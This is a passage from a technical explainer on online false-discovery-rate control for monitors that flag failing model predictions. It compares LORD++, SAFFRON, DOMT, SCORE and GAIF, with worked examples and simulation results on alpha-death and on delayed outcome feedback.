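SAFFRON's advantage over LORD++ grows with the share of cases that are failures. If half of all cases are failures with small p-values, SAFFRON's estimate of the number of false alarms is about half of LORD++'s at the same thresholds. In the running example, where 2% of cases are failures, it is only about 2% lower. Simulations of 1,000 tests by Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues show the same pattern. SAFFRON does much better than LORD++ as the share of failures grows, but in one of their two settings it does no better when failures are few.

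The small saving can also turn into a loss, because the calibration-conditional correction raises p-values. More than half of the normal cases can then end up above 0.5, in which case SAFFRON uses up more than α_j per normal case on average. GAIF is designed to reduce the same waste using confirmed outcomes instead of p-values.

### The level where spending and earning balance

The constraint doesn't tell an operator what threshold to expect in the long run. A rough answer comes from pretending that the threshold is the same for every case and asking when a day's alarms pay for a day's tests. Let F(u) be the share of failures with a p-value of at most u. Spending and earning balance when:

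u = α × [(1 − π) × u + π × F(u)]

In the running example, the two bell curves are about 2.5 standard deviations apart. With 20 failures and 980 normal cases a day, three possible thresholds give:

| Threshold | Budget spent per day | True alarms | False alarms | Budget earned per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| 0.00045 | 0.45 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

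The budget balances at a threshold of about 0.00045, where the monitor catches a fifth of the failures. At a lower threshold, alarms add more to the budget than tests use, so the budget grows and the threshold can rise, while at a higher one the budget shrinks. SAFFRON's 2% saving raises the balance point only to about 0.00046.

This is a rough, unpublished approximation, but it agrees with a formula in *Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) for the expected change in wealth per test under Foster and Stine's original rule. Setting that change to zero in the running example also gives about 0.00045. Cook and colleagues prove more generally that wealth tends to shrink when nearly all cases are normal or when the tests have little power.

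The balance falls sharply when failures are rarer. If 0.2% of cases were failures instead of 2%, the balance would fall to about 0.000007, and the monitor would catch only about 3% of failures. An ordinary conformal p-value can be that small only if the calibration set has at least about 140,000 normal cases.

Even the figure of one fifth is optimistic for LORD++ with weights of j^(−1.6). These weights put 82% of each reward into the next ten cases, which contain 0.2 failures on average, so most of the budget goes to high thresholds for normal cases. Raising a threshold tenfold catches far fewer than ten times as many failures, so using the budget in bursts catches fewer failures than spreading it evenly. Steep weights make sense when failures tend to cluster.

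### When the budget runs out

Until the first alarm, the LORD++ threshold depends only on how many cases the monitor has tested. With the same settings, it falls as follows:

| Tests without an alarm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00055 |
| 100 | 0.000014 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000035 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000009 |

After 10,000 tests without an alarm, a normal case has a 9 in a billion chance of triggering one. In the running example, the monitor has about a 40% chance of reaching this point, even though the first 10,000 cases contain about 200 failures. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this "alpha-death".

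As with LOND, alarms become impossible much sooner with ordinary conformal p-values. With 2,222 calibration cases, there is a nearly 90% chance that the first 11 cases trigger no alarm, and if they don't, no alarm is possible from case 12 onwards.

The problem goes beyond one choice of weights. *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing* (Hao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream whose first half contains only normal cases and whose second half contains only failures. It proves that if a rule's thresholds add up to less than 1 as long as no alarm occurs, as with LOND, LORD and SAFFRON, the expected number of missed failures grows in proportion to the length of the stream.

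The proof first shows that the initial half of the stream has a good chance of producing no false alarm, so the second half starts with very low thresholds. It then shows that the remaining thresholds add up to so little that, with a probability that doesn't approach zero as the stream gets longer, no failure triggers an alarm.

The second step assumes that, for some fixed number L, failures are at most L times as likely as normal cases to have a p-value below any given level. Exact p-values from two bell curves violate this. At a threshold of 0.00045, a failure is about 450 times as likely as a normal case to trigger an alarm, and at 9 in a billion, over 90,000 times as likely. A monitor with exact p-values could therefore recover. If a burst of failures followed 10,000 quiet cases, the monitor would have an even chance of raising its first alarm within about 900 failures, and the threshold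 would then jump.

Conformal p-values from a fixed calibration set satisfy the assumption with L = n + 1. Even with random tie-breaking, a failure that scores higher than every calibration case rarely gets a p-value far below 1/(n + 1). Suppose a monitor with 2,222 calibration cases has gone 10,000 cases without an alarm, and every case after that is a failure with the highest possible score. The monitor still has a 72% chance of never raising an alarm.

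### Spreading the budget more evenly

The easiest remedy is to choose flatter weights before the monitor starts. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues suggest a default that Javanmard and Montanari derived for bell-curve scores, with γ_j proportional to log(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(log j)). Compared with weights proportional to j^(−1.6), this default lowers the first threshold from about 0.022 to about 0.0025, but makes the threshold after 10,000 tests without an alarm about 18 times higher. In the running example with exact p-values, the chance of running 10,000 tests without an alarm falls from about 40% to about 15%.

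Javanmard and Montanari's lower bound on power helps explain the difference. The bound describes a simplified rule that discards its earlier budget after each alarm. With weights of j^(−1.6) and bell-curve scores, each of its alarms has a fixed chance of being the last, so the rule eventually stops raising alarms for good. With the default weights, another alarm always follows eventually. LORD++ keeps the budget from earlier alarms, so it does better than the simplified rule in both cases.

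An operator who expects failures to arrive at random can go further and spread each allotment evenly over the next 10,000 cases. The starting threshold is then 0.000005, and the chance of no alarm in the first 10,000 cases drops to about 0.5%. As alarms accumulate, the threshold rises towards the balance level. This method needs a much larger calibration set, because a conformal p-value of 0.000005 requires about 200,000 normal cases, which is over six months of traffic in the running example.

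### Forgetting old alarms and starting again

A full budget can also lead to a run of false alarms. If a cluster of failures produces 100 true alarms, they add about 10 false alarms to the budget. When the failures stop, the monitor can raise about ten false alarms in a row and still meet the target for the whole stream. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this "piggybacking". Cook and colleagues illustrate it with a stream in which 99% of the first 100 hypotheses are likely to be non-null, but only 5% of the next 100. On that stream, an alpha-investing rule made eight false discoveries after the change.

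Ramdas, Yang and colleagues respond with a measure that gives recent alarms more weight, the decaying-memory FDR. Each alarm counts as 1 when it occurs, and its weight shrinks by a factor δ with every later test. The measure is the expected value of:

(total weight of false alarms) / max(total weight of all alarms, 1)

Their rule for controlling it, mem-LORD++, shrinks the rewards from old alarms in the same way. In a simulation with 1,000 mostly non-null tests followed by 1,000 mostly null ones, recent false discoveries rose sharply under LORD++ after the change. With δ = 0.99, mem-LORD++ smoothed out most of that rise and lost little power.

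The operator has to match δ to the volume of cases. With δ = 0.99, an alarm loses about 63% of its weight within 100 tests, which is less than two and a half hours of traffic in the running example. A memory of about a month needs a δ of about 0.99997.

Decaying memory does not restore an exhausted budget, because mem-LORD++ never sets a higher threshold than LORD++ would after the same alarms. In a simulation where 1% of hypotheses were non-null, mem-LORD++ ran out of budget and made no further discoveries. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues therefore pause testing when the budget gets too low, and restart it with a fresh budget once the total weight of past alarms falls below a small limit. With this change, mem-LORD++ made discoveries again in the simulation.

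When the memory is long, many failures can go untested during the pause. With their limit of 0.1, a single new alarm takes about 230 tests to fade at δ = 0.99. With a one-month memory, it takes about 69,000 tests, or 69 days, and about 1,400 failures would go untested in that time.

Restarting at fixed times avoids the pause, and Ramdas, Yang and colleagues mention a calendar year or a financial quarter as possible periods. A fresh budget of 0.05 allows at most 0.05 expected false alarms before the first alarm. Even if the operator restarted LORD++ every day, a 30-day month without failures would average fewer than two false alarms. But each guarantee covers only one period. In a long stream without failures, the restarts would eventually produce an alarm, and every alarm would be false, so the FDR over the whole stream would approach 1.

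For a monitor with rare failures, scheduled restarts are probably better than pauses, because reviewers can handle an occasional extra false alarm more easily than the operator can handle two months without monitoring.

### Raising the threshold at random

Hao and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the monitor running. Their method, Decoupled-OMT (DOMT), takes the threshold from an ordinary rule such as LORD++ and adds a random amount:

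α_t = (threshold from the ordinary rule) + κ × α × Z_t / √t

Z_t is a random number between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses κ. The increase shrinks over time, but far more slowly than the LORD++ threshold does after a long period without alarms. With κ = 1 and α = 0.1, the increase averages 0.0005 at case 10,000, which is close to the balance level. The ordinary rule runs in the background without the increases, so alarms that occur only because of an increase add nothing to the budget.

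Since the increase is never negative, DOMT flags every case that the ordinary rule would flag. On average, it raises at most κ × α × √t extra false alarms by case t, or about 10 by case 10,000 and 100 by case 1,000,000. They are more frequent early on, with about one in the first 100 cases.

Those false alarms weaken the guarantee. Hao and colleagues prove only that DOMT keeps the FDR below the target in the long run, under conditions that include a steady supply of discoveries. During a quiet period every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes the FDP 100%. They also give a bound for finite streams, but it is too loose to be useful in the running example. At case 10,000, with 95% confidence, it allows the FDP to rise by about 132 divided by the number of alarms. At the balance level the monitor would have raised about 45 alarms by then, so the bound is above 1, which the FDP can never exceed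 anyway.

The trade is worthwhile only if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm. Hao and colleagues derive the break-even ratio for streams with a quiet period followed by a mix of normal cases and failures. Their theorem assumes weak evidence, meaning that a very small p-value is less than 1/α times as likely for a failure as for a normal case. If α = 0.1 and 2% of cases after the quiet period are failures, a miss must be at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm when the first half of the stream is quiet, and at least 97 times as bad when the first 90% is quiet.

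The theorem also implies that when evidence is weak, the number of failures DOMT recovers grows with the square root of the stream's length, while the number it misses grows in proportion to the length. DOMT does better with stronger evidence, and it found more delayed failures than LOND, LORD and SAFFRON in simulations by Hao and colleagues. It suits an operator who is worried about missing failures and doesn't need a strict FDR guarantee.

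### Refunding excess evidence

Another way to make the budget last longer is to deduct less from it for alarms with overwhelming evidence. *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) does this for rules that use e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 for a normal case, whatever happened earlier. The monitor raises an alarm on case t when its e-value e_t is at least 1/α_t. *e-GAI* (2025) introduced e-value versions of LORD and SAFFRON, called e-LORD and e-SAFFRON, which control the FDR without requiring independent cases.

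These rules deduct the same amount from the error budget whether a test's e-value barely reaches the level needed for an alarm or far exceeds it. SCORE restores the excess, α_t × e_t − 1, up to the amount deducted for the test. If the threshold α_t is 0.001, an alarm needs an e-value of 1,000. An e-value of 1,000.5 restores half the deduction, and one of 1,001 or more restores all of it. The restored amount raises later thresholds, and Kuang and colleagues prove that SCORE still controls the FDR.

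Because the refund is capped, it barely helps e-LORD when alarms are rare. At the balance level in the running example, about 4.5 of 1,000 daily tests trigger an alarm. Refunding everything those tests used would return less than 0.5% of the budget used that day. SCORE also cannot restore an exhausted budget, because a refund requires an alarm. Kuang and colleagues note that there is little to refund when no e-value crosses the threshold.

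A stronger version, SCORE+, also reduces how much past tests count against the false alarm limit whenever a new alarm arrives. It divides the total for all past tests by the current number of alarms, much as LORD++ does, while e-LORD fixes each test's amount when the test takes place. SCORE+ needs an extra assumption, roughly that a larger e-value for a normal case never reduces the final number of alarms. This holds if the e-values are independent and extra evidence never lowers a threshold, but an operator who relies on independence could use LORD++ instead.

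Kuang and colleagues tested the methods on 417,026 measurements of how chemicals affect yeast growth, with a target of 0.1:

| Method | LORD type | SAFFRON type |
|---|---|---|
| Original e-value rule | 25,954 | 29,867 |
| SCORE | 28,808 | 37,748 |
| SCORE+ | 44,210 | 43,624 |

SCORE made 11% more discoveries than e-LORD, and SCORE+ made 70% more. But even e-LORD made a discovery in about 6% of tests, and at least 30% of hypotheses in the simulations were non-null. A monitor for rare failures raises far fewer alarms, so it gets far fewer refunds.

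The yeast data came as p-values, which Kuang and colleagues converted into e-values with a standard formula. With that conversion, the monitor in the running example would catch about 2% of failures instead of 20%, because at a threshold of 0.00045, a case would need a p-value of about 0.0000027 to trigger an alarm.

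## Returning budget when failures are confirmed

LORD++ deducts from the budget for every test as if the case were normal. If an operator later confirms that the case was a failure, the deduction was unnecessary, because an alarm on a failure can't be false. GAIF (generalized alpha-investing with feedback) returns the deducted amount to the budget. Lu and colleagues proposed GAIF in 2025 and published a revised version in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

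### The slack in LORD++

*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), a review of the field, describes LORD++ as a rule that keeps an estimate of the FDP at or below the target. The estimate is the sum of all thresholds so far, divided by max(R(t), 1). Because the sum includes the thresholds for tests of failures, the estimate is too high whenever the stream contains failures.

This matters more when failures are common. If half of all cases are failures and the threshold stays roughly constant, half of the total comes from failures, and LORD++ with a target of 10% keeps the false alarm share at about 5%. *e-GAI* calls LORD++ very conservative in streams like this. In the running example, where 2% of cases are failures, the share is about 9.8%, so returning budget would gain little.

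### The estimate and the update

GAIF corrects the total as outcomes arrive. When the monitor tests case t, the operator knows the outcomes of some earlier cases and not of others. The GAIF estimate is:

GAIF estimate = [sum of α_j × (1 − θ_j) over cases with known outcomes + sum of α_j over all other cases] / max(R(t), 1)

A confirmed failure has θ_j = 1 and adds nothing. A confirmed normal case adds α_j, and so does a case whose outcome is still unknown, including case t itself. Any rule that keeps this estimate at or below α counts as a GAIF rule. The same requirement can be written as a limit on spending:

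α_1 + α_2 + … + α_t ≤ α × max(R(t), 1) + (sum of α_j over confirmed failures)

The first term on the right is the LORD++ limit, and the second is the budget that GAIF returns.

That leaves open how to spend the returned budget. Lu and colleagues spread each refund over later cases, using the same weights as for alarm rewards:

α_t = (LORD++ threshold for case t) + (sum of γ_(t−j) × α_j over confirmed failures j)

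Since the weights add up to 1, the refunds for case j never exceed its original charge, and the thresholds stay within the limit. Given the same earlier alarms, the GAIF threshold is never lower than the LORD++ threshold. If no outcome ever arrives, the two thresholds are identical.

For each new case, the procedure is:

1. Compute the p-value p_t.
2. Update the list of cases with known outcomes.
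3. Compute α_t from the past alarms and the confirmed failures.
4. Raise an alarm if p_t ≤ α_t.
5. Store α_t until the outcome of case t arrives.

The refund for a case equals the threshold at which the monitor tested it, so the operator has to store that threshold until the outcome arrives. With a delay of 30,000 tests, as in the running example, the operator stores about 30,000 thresholds at any time.

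Each test uses some of the budget, whether or not it raises an alarm, so the operator can return that budget when a case is confirmed as a failure, even if the monitor missed it. If the case turns out to be normal, its budget is not returned. The wait for returned budget therefore depends on how long failures take to confirm. Suppose a hospital's model predicts no readmission and the patient returns on day 4. The operator can return the budget for that case the same day, even though confirming a correct prediction of no readmission for another patient takes the full 30 days.

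### A failure confirmed two tests late

The LORD++ example in the previous section used α = 0.1, s_0 = 0.05 and weights proportional to j^(−1.6), with alarms on cases 5 and 7. Suppose both alarms were false, case 8 was a failure the monitor missed, and every other case was normal. Outcomes arrive with a delay of d = 2, so the operator knows the outcome of case 8 when the monitor tests case 11.

| Case | Truth | LORD++ part | Refund | GAIF threshold | Alarm |
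|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | normal | 0.0017 | 0 | 0.0017 | yes |
| 6 | normal | 0.0231 | 0 | 0.0231 | no |
| 7 | normal | 0.0082 | 0 | 0.0082 | yes |
| 8 | failure | 0.0483 | 0 | 0.0483 | no |
| 9 | normal | 0.0175 | 0 | 0.0175 | no |
| 10 | normal | 0.0098 | 0 | 0.0098 | no |
| 11 | normal | 0.0065 | 0.0036 | 0.0101 | no |
| 12 | normal | 0.0047 | 0.0023 | 0.0070 | no |

Case 8 used 0.0483 of the budget. Case 11 comes three places later, so it receives 0.0483 times the third weight, 0.0754, which is 0.0036. Case 12 receives 0.0483 times the fourth weight, 0.0476. A p-value of 0.008 on case 11 would have triggered an alarm under GAIF but not under LORD++.

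If the outcome of case 8 had arrived immediately, the refund would have started with the first weight, and the threshold for case 9 would have risen from 0.0175 to 0.0386. With a delay of two, the shares meant for cases 9 and 10, which make up 58% of the refund, are permanently lost. In general, a delay of d removes the first d weights from each refund.

The GAIF constraint doesn't require this loss. An operator could start the weights when the outcome arrives instead of when the monitor tests the case. The threshold for case 11 would then be 0.0276, and the whole 0.0483 would eventually return to the budget. The total refund for case 8 would not exceed its charge, so the limit on spending would hold and both guarantees below would still apply. Lu and colleagues don't discuss this version, but it looks like an easy improvement for anyone with a long delay.

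### What the theorems guarantee

Lu and colleagues prove two results, and both hold at every point in the stream. The weaker one is that mFDR(t) ≤ α if every normal case satisfies:

Pr(p_t ≤ α_t | earlier alarms and known outcomes) ≤ α_t

This condition, called conditional super-uniformity, requires a normal case's p-value to be valid even given all the earlier alarms and all the outcomes that have arrived. LORD++ requires this given the alarms alone, so GAIF's condition is slightly stronger. A faulty data feed could violate it by both causing failures and making normal cases look suspicious. Confirmed failures would then indicate that the next normal case is likely to have a small p-value, and GAIF would raise the threshold when a false alarm was already more likely.

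The stronger result is that FDR(t) ≤ α. It has two conditions:

- The p-values of normal cases are independent of one another and of the failures' p-values.
- The thresholds are monotone, meaning that an extra past alarm, or an outcome of "failure" instead of "normal", never lowers a later threshold.

The GAIF update meets the second condition automatically, because alarms and confirmed failures only add terms to the formula, and raising an earlier threshold also raises any refund based on it. Whether independence holds depends on the data and on how the operator computes the p-values.

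### Why late outcomes cost power but not validity

The mFDR proof differs from the one for LORD++ in one step. The expected number of false alarms is again at most the expected sum of the thresholds used on normal cases, which is the sum of α_j × (1 − θ_j) over all cases. For cases with known outcomes, the GAIF total contains these terms. For the others, it contains α_j, which is at least as large whatever the outcome. The constraint caps the total as before, so mFDR(t) ≤ α.

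A late outcome can therefore only make the total too large. When the monitor tested case 10 in the example, the operator didn't yet know that case 8 was a failure, so the total still included 0.0483 for it. This made the estimate too high and the thresholds lower than they could have been. Lower thresholds reduce power, but they can't produce too many false alarms. This holds for any delay, even if the delay differs from case to case.

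The FDR is harder because it is the expected value of a ratio. A false alarm on case j adds to the number of false alarms, but it also adds to R(t), and it may raise later thresholds and so lead to further alarms. Lu and colleagues deal with this by adapting a lemma from Ramdas, Yang and colleagues. It compares the real stream with an imaginary replay in which case j is certain to trigger an alarm:

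1. Take a normal case j and replay the stream with p_j set to 0. All the other p-values and all the true outcomes stay the same. Let R* be the number of alarms in the replay up to case t.
2. If case j triggered an alarm in the real stream, the replay is identical to it, so R(t) = R*. The contribution of case j to the FDP is then 1/R*. If case j triggered no alarm, its contribution is zero.
3. R* doesn't depend on the real p_j, because the replay doesn't use it. By independence, the expected contribution of case j is therefore at most the expected value of α_j/R*.
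4. Monotone thresholds mean that the extra alarm in the replay can only lead to more alarms later, so R* is at least max(R(t), 1). The expected contribution is then at most the expected value of α_j / max(R(t), 1).
5. Adding up these bounds over all normal cases gives at most the expected GAIF estimate, which the rule keeps at or below α.

Suppose the monitor tests a normal case at 0.01 and the replay has 20 alarms. The case then contributes at most 0.01/20, or 0.0005, to the FDR. If the real stream has only 15 alarms because the case didn't trigger one, the GAIF estimate includes 0.01/15, or about 0.00067, for the same case, which is more than the case can contribute.

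The replay changes one p-value but keeps every true outcome the same. The proof therefore assumes that an alarm on one case never changes whether another case fails.

### A confirmed false alarm keeps its charge

GAIF returns the charge for a confirmed failure, but confirming a false alarm has no effect. The false alarm keeps its original charge of α_j and the reward it earned as an alarm.

In the worked example, both alarms were false, and the operator knew this by the time the monitor tested case 10. The FDP was 100%, but the GAIF estimate after case 10 was 7.2%. It fell to 5.3% after case 11 because the charge for case 8 had dropped out. The two false alarms had together added 0.15 to the budget for later tests, and the monitor continued to use it.

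This follows from how the budget works. A normal case tested at 0.0017 has about a 1 in 600 chance of a false alarm. If the monitor tests 600 such cases, the charges add up to about 1, which is the expected number of false alarms. The charge for the false alarm on case 5 is therefore spread over hundreds of similar tests, most of which trigger no alarm. A rule that kept all those charges and also charged a whole error for the false alarm would count the same error twice.

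The accounting is right on average if the p-values are valid. It doesn't correct for bad luck or detect when the p-values are wrong. Suppose that in the running example normal cases trigger alarms five times as often as they should at every threshold. The extra false alarms add to the budget, so the threshold settles at about 0.0011 instead of 0.00045. About half of all alarms are then false, but the GAIF estimate stays at or below 10% throughout.

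With an error of a factor of ten, the monitor would spend an average of 0.1 from its budget between one false alarm and the next, and each false alarm after the first would return 0.1 to it. The monitor could therefore keep raising alarms indefinitely in a stream with no failures, even while reviewers confirmed that every one was false.

Confirming that an alarm was correct doesn't change much either. At a threshold of 0.00045, every alarm adds 0.1 to the budget when it occurs, and a correct one adds another 0.00045 when the operator confirms it. When failures are rare and thresholds are low, GAIF therefore behaves almost the same whether reviewers find its alarms right or wrong.

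The FDR proof doesn't hold if a rule lowers the threshold after confirmed false alarms. An extra alarm on a normal case would then reduce later thresholds, and the replay could have fewer alarms than the real stream. The mFDR proof doesn't require monotone thresholds, so such a rule can still control mFDR.

GAIF also shares two weaknesses with LORD++, piggybacking and alpha-death. Lu and colleagues suggest decaying memory as a possible remedy but leave it to future work. Refunds can't restore an exhausted budget, because each one returns only what its test used, and by then tests use almost nothing.

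### Adaptive GAIF

GAIF extends LORD++, and Adaptive GAIF applies the same idea to SAFFRON. SAFFRON already avoids charging for most failures, since it charges only for cases with a p-value above λ, which is usually 0.5. It still charges for a failure that looks normal enough to have a p-value above λ. Adaptive GAIF removes that charge once the operator confirms the failure. Its estimate is:

Adaptive GAIF estimate = [sum of α_j/(1 − λ) over cases with p_j > λ that are not confirmed failures] / max(R(t), 1)

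The threshold is the SAFFRON threshold plus refunds for confirmed failures with p-values above λ, and the total is capped at λ. Each refund moves to the next weight in the sequence only when a new p-value exceeds λ, as do the terms of the SAFFRON threshold.

The guarantees have the same form as those for GAIF. For mFDR control, the p-value of a normal case must also be valid given which earlier p-values were at or below λ. For FDR control, a past p-value at or below λ must never lead to a lower threshold than a past p-value above λ would. The proof has one extra step, which uses the fact that SAFFRON's charge for a normal case still averages at least α_j.

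Adaptive GAIF has less left to refund, however. In the running example, only about one failure in 155 has a p-value above 0.5, so with 20 failures a day it gets a refund about once every eight days. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, Adaptive GAIF does better than GAIF when failures are a small share of cases and worse when they are a large share. The advantage when the share is small comes from SAFFRON's way of spending the budget, and the outcomes contribute little to it.

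With alarm-only feedback, Adaptive GAIF has exactly the same thresholds as SAFFRON. Every case with an alarm has p_j ≤ α_j, and the cap keeps α_j at or below λ, so SAFFRON never deducted budget for it. Adaptive GAIF could return budget only for missed failures, which alarm-only feedback does not reveal. Plain GAIF does benefit from alarm-only feedback, because LORD++ deducts budget for every test, including those that lead to true alarms.

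Lu and colleagues also considered a more direct way to use outcomes in SAFFRON. SAFFRON stays at the same place in the sequence of weights whenever a p-value is at or below λ, which keeps the threshold from falling. The alternative stays in place only for confirmed failures, but it has the same FDR guarantee without having to multiply the threshold by 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5, SAFFRON also stays in place for about half of normal cases, so its threshold falls more slowly than the alternative's. In a simulation where 30% of hypotheses were non-null, SAFFRON had more power than the alternative at every λ above 0.3.

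### Why LOND can't reward true alarms more

LOND is the rule that tolerates the dependence between p-values from a fixed calibration set, so using outcomes to improve it would be useful. Its threshold, α × γ_t × (R(t − 1) + 1), counts true and false alarms equally. Lu and colleagues show that giving more weight to alarms confirmed as correct can't work.

Let a be the number of true alarms before case t and b the number of false ones. Their modified rule replaces R(t − 1) + 1, which equals a + b + 1, with:

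2w × a + 2(1 − w) × b + 1

The operator chooses w between 0 and 1. At w = 1/2 the rule is ordinary LOND, and a higher w gives more weight to true alarms. With three true alarms, one false alarm and w = 0.75, the multiplier is 6 instead of 5, so the threshold is 20% higher.

In the FDR bound for LOND, dividing the threshold of each normal case by R(t − 1) + 1 cancels the multiplier and leaves α × γ_t. The weights γ_t add up to at most 1, so the total is at most α. With the new multiplier, the same division leaves 1.2 × α × γ_t, so the total can exceed α. The change raises power only if the new multiplier is larger than the old one, and in that case the bound no longer holds term by term.

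This rules out only one use of outcomes. LOND's bound adds up only the weights of normal cases, so a confirmed failure's weight is wasted, just as its charge is under LORD++. An operator who learns every outcome could in principle reuse that weight for later cases. Lu and colleagues do something similar for the e-value rule e-LORD. For LOND, the gain would be small when failures are rare, since only about 2% of the weights in the running example fall on failures.

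### Safe rules for a growing calibration set

Conformal p-values from a growing calibration set don't meet GAIF's independence condition, even if every outcome arrives immediately, because the monitor ranks each failure against earlier normal cases. For example, suppose the normal cases in the calibration set happen to have low scores. A failure then stands out more and is more likely to trigger an alarm. The next normal case also stands out more, because the monitor ranks it against the same low scores. So after an alarm on a failure, the next normal case is more likely than usual to have a small p-value, and GAIF has just raised the threshold in response to that alarm. The condition for mFDR control can fail as well.

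The "safe" versions of GAIF and Adaptive GAIF avoid the problem. They use the same threshold formulas, except that only alarms confirmed as false earn a reward. An alarm on a failure earns no reward, although the failure's charge still returns to the budget. The operator needs each outcome before the next test to know whether to add the reward. When outcomes arrive later, the operator can split the stream into d + 1 sub-streams, as described earlier, so that each outcome arrives before the next test in its sub-stream. This keeps the mFDR guarantee.

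The safe rule rewards a monitor only for its mistakes, to keep information about the failures' p-values out of the thresholds. Each threshold depends only on the p-values of earlier normal cases and on which cases were failures. Neither helps predict the p-value of the next normal case, so that p-value stays valid.

The rest of the proof is a short chain of inequalities. The safe rule keeps the total charge for normal cases at or below α × max(V(t), 1), where V(t) is the number of false alarms. Since the p-values are valid, this gives:

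E[V(t)] ≤ α × E[max(V(t), 1)] ≤ α × E[max(R(t), 1)]

The second inequality holds because false alarms cannot outnumber all alarms. The chain therefore gives mFDR(t) ≤ α. Lu and colleagues leave open whether the procedure also controls FDR, because alarms on failures still count in the denominator of the FDP and may depend on the p-values of normal cases.

The first inequality also shows how little the safe rule allows. Since max(V(t), 1) is at most V(t) + 1, it implies:

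E[V(t)] ≤ α / (1 − α)

With a target of 0.1, the safe rule limits the expected number of false alarms to 0.11 over the monitor's entire life, however long it runs and however many failures it catches. At the balance level in the running example, LORD++ produces that many in about six hours. The safe rule is therefore close to the fixed budget that alpha-investing was meant to improve on, except that tests of failures don't use up any of the budget. In one simulation by Lu and colleagues, with a target of 0.2 and failures making up half of all cases, the safe version of GAIF caught 1.1% of failures, compared with 79% for the ordinary version.

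An operator who must follow the safe rule can still use the budget sooner. Lu and colleagues start with half of the target, s_0 = α/2, and release the other half only after a false alarm. With a target of 0.1, the charges for normal cases before the first false alarm total at most 0.05, so the chance that the other half is ever released is at most 5%. Setting s_0 = α is also valid and doubles the starting thresholds.

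Ordinary GAIF kept the FDR below the target when Lu and colleagues ran it on p-values from a growing calibration set, but nobody has proved that it always does. An operator who needs a proof is better off using the corrected p-values from a fixed calibration set, because GAIF's guarantee can then hold for most such sets while the method still rewards true alarms.

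## How much late outcomes help

GAIF keeps its guarantee at any delay, so late outcomes affect only its power. Lu and colleagues measured this effect by averaging over 500 simulation runs, each with 1,000 tests and a target of 0.1. Scores for normal cases came from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each of the other cases, the mean was itself drawn from a bell curve with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1. GAIF's starting budget was half the target, and its weights were proportional to j^(−1.6).

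### Power by failure share and delay

The table gives the share of non-null cases that triggered an alarm when every outcome eventually arrived.

| Rule | 10% non-null | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIF, no delay | 0.8% | 7.0% | 32.8% | 77.5% |
| GAIF, d = 10 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 32.6% |
| GAIF, d = 100 | 0.7% | 2.9% | 11.4% | 26.6% |
| LORD++ | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| Adaptive GAIF, no delay | 1.1% | 8.7% | 33.1% | 74.1% |
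| Adaptive GAIF, d = 10 | 1.1% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 65.4% |
| Adaptive GAIF, d = 100 | 1.0% | 7.5% | 27.9% | 59.9% |
| SAFFRON | 1.0% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 58.8% |

The FDR stayed below the target in every setting. When 80% of cases were non-null, GAIF lost more than half of its power with a delay of only ten tests. Adaptive GAIF lost much less. When 10% were non-null, the delay hardly mattered, because even instant outcomes added almost nothing. Of about 100 failures, GAIF caught an average of 0.8 with instant outcomes and 0.7 with a delay of 100 tests.

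### Why rare failures return so little

Suppose the threshold is steady and every outcome arrives before the next test. GAIF gets back whatever it spent on failures and can spend it on later cases. A share π of those cases are failures too, so that share of the money comes back again, and so on. One unit of budget therefore pays for this much testing:

1 + π + π² + π³ + … = 1/(1 − π)

| Share of non-null cases | Spending per unit of budget |
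|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 10% | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |

Using the extra budget also produces more alarms, which add to the budget, so the threshold can rise by more than the multiplier. In the running example, instant outcomes would make little difference. They would raise the balance level from about 0.00045 to 0.00046, and the monitor would catch one more failure about every 17 days.

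Refunds help far more in release monitoring, where the non-null cases are the good outputs. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI-written reports are good and the hospital wants at most 5% of released reports to be bad. Suppose also that the test separates good reports from bad ones as well as the monitor in the running example separates failures from normal cases. At its balance level, LORD++ has a threshold of about 0.034 and releases 74% of the good reports. Only 0.5% of the released reports are bad, a tenth of what the hospital allows. With instant outcomes, GAIF could raise the threshold to about 0.47 and release 99% of the good reports, with 5% of released reports being bad.

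### Why a short delay costs so much

Those multipliers apply only if the whole refund is spent again. In the published update, a delay of d removes the first d weights from each refund, and when the weights are j^(−1.6), the first few make up most of the total.

| Delay d | Share of a refund ever spent again | Multiplier, 2% non-null | Multiplier, 80% non-null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.02 | 5 |
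| 10 | 18% | 1.004 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.001 | 1.04 |
| 300 | 2.4% | 1.0005 | 1.02 |
| 30,000 | 0.15% | 1.00003 | 1.001 |

The simulated false alarm shares fit this explanation. When 80% of cases are non-null, a rule that spends its whole budget without refunds should have an FDR of about 2%, because only a fifth of its spending goes to normal cases. Multiplying that 2% by 5, 1.17 and 1.04 gives 10%, 2.3% and 2.1% for the three simulated delays. Lu and colleagues found 8.7%, 2.2% and 2.0%.

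At a delay of 30,000 tests, as in the running example, the refunds would help the monitor catch only one more failure about every 30 years, by the same rough estimate.

Flatter weights lose less in principle. With the default weights that Javanmard and Montanari derived, about 56% of the total weight lies beyond place 30,000, but that weight is spread so thinly that only about 13% of a refund would come back within ten years.

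Adaptive GAIF is less sensitive to delay for two reasons. First, most of its advantage over plain LORD++ comes from the p-values, which are available immediately. Second, its refunds move along the sequence of weights only when a new p-value exceeds 0.5. When 80% of cases are non-null, fewer than one case in five has such a p-value, so ten tests use up only one or two weights. At d = 10, Adaptive GAIF kept about 43% of its gain over SAFFRON.

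### Starting the refund when the outcome arrives

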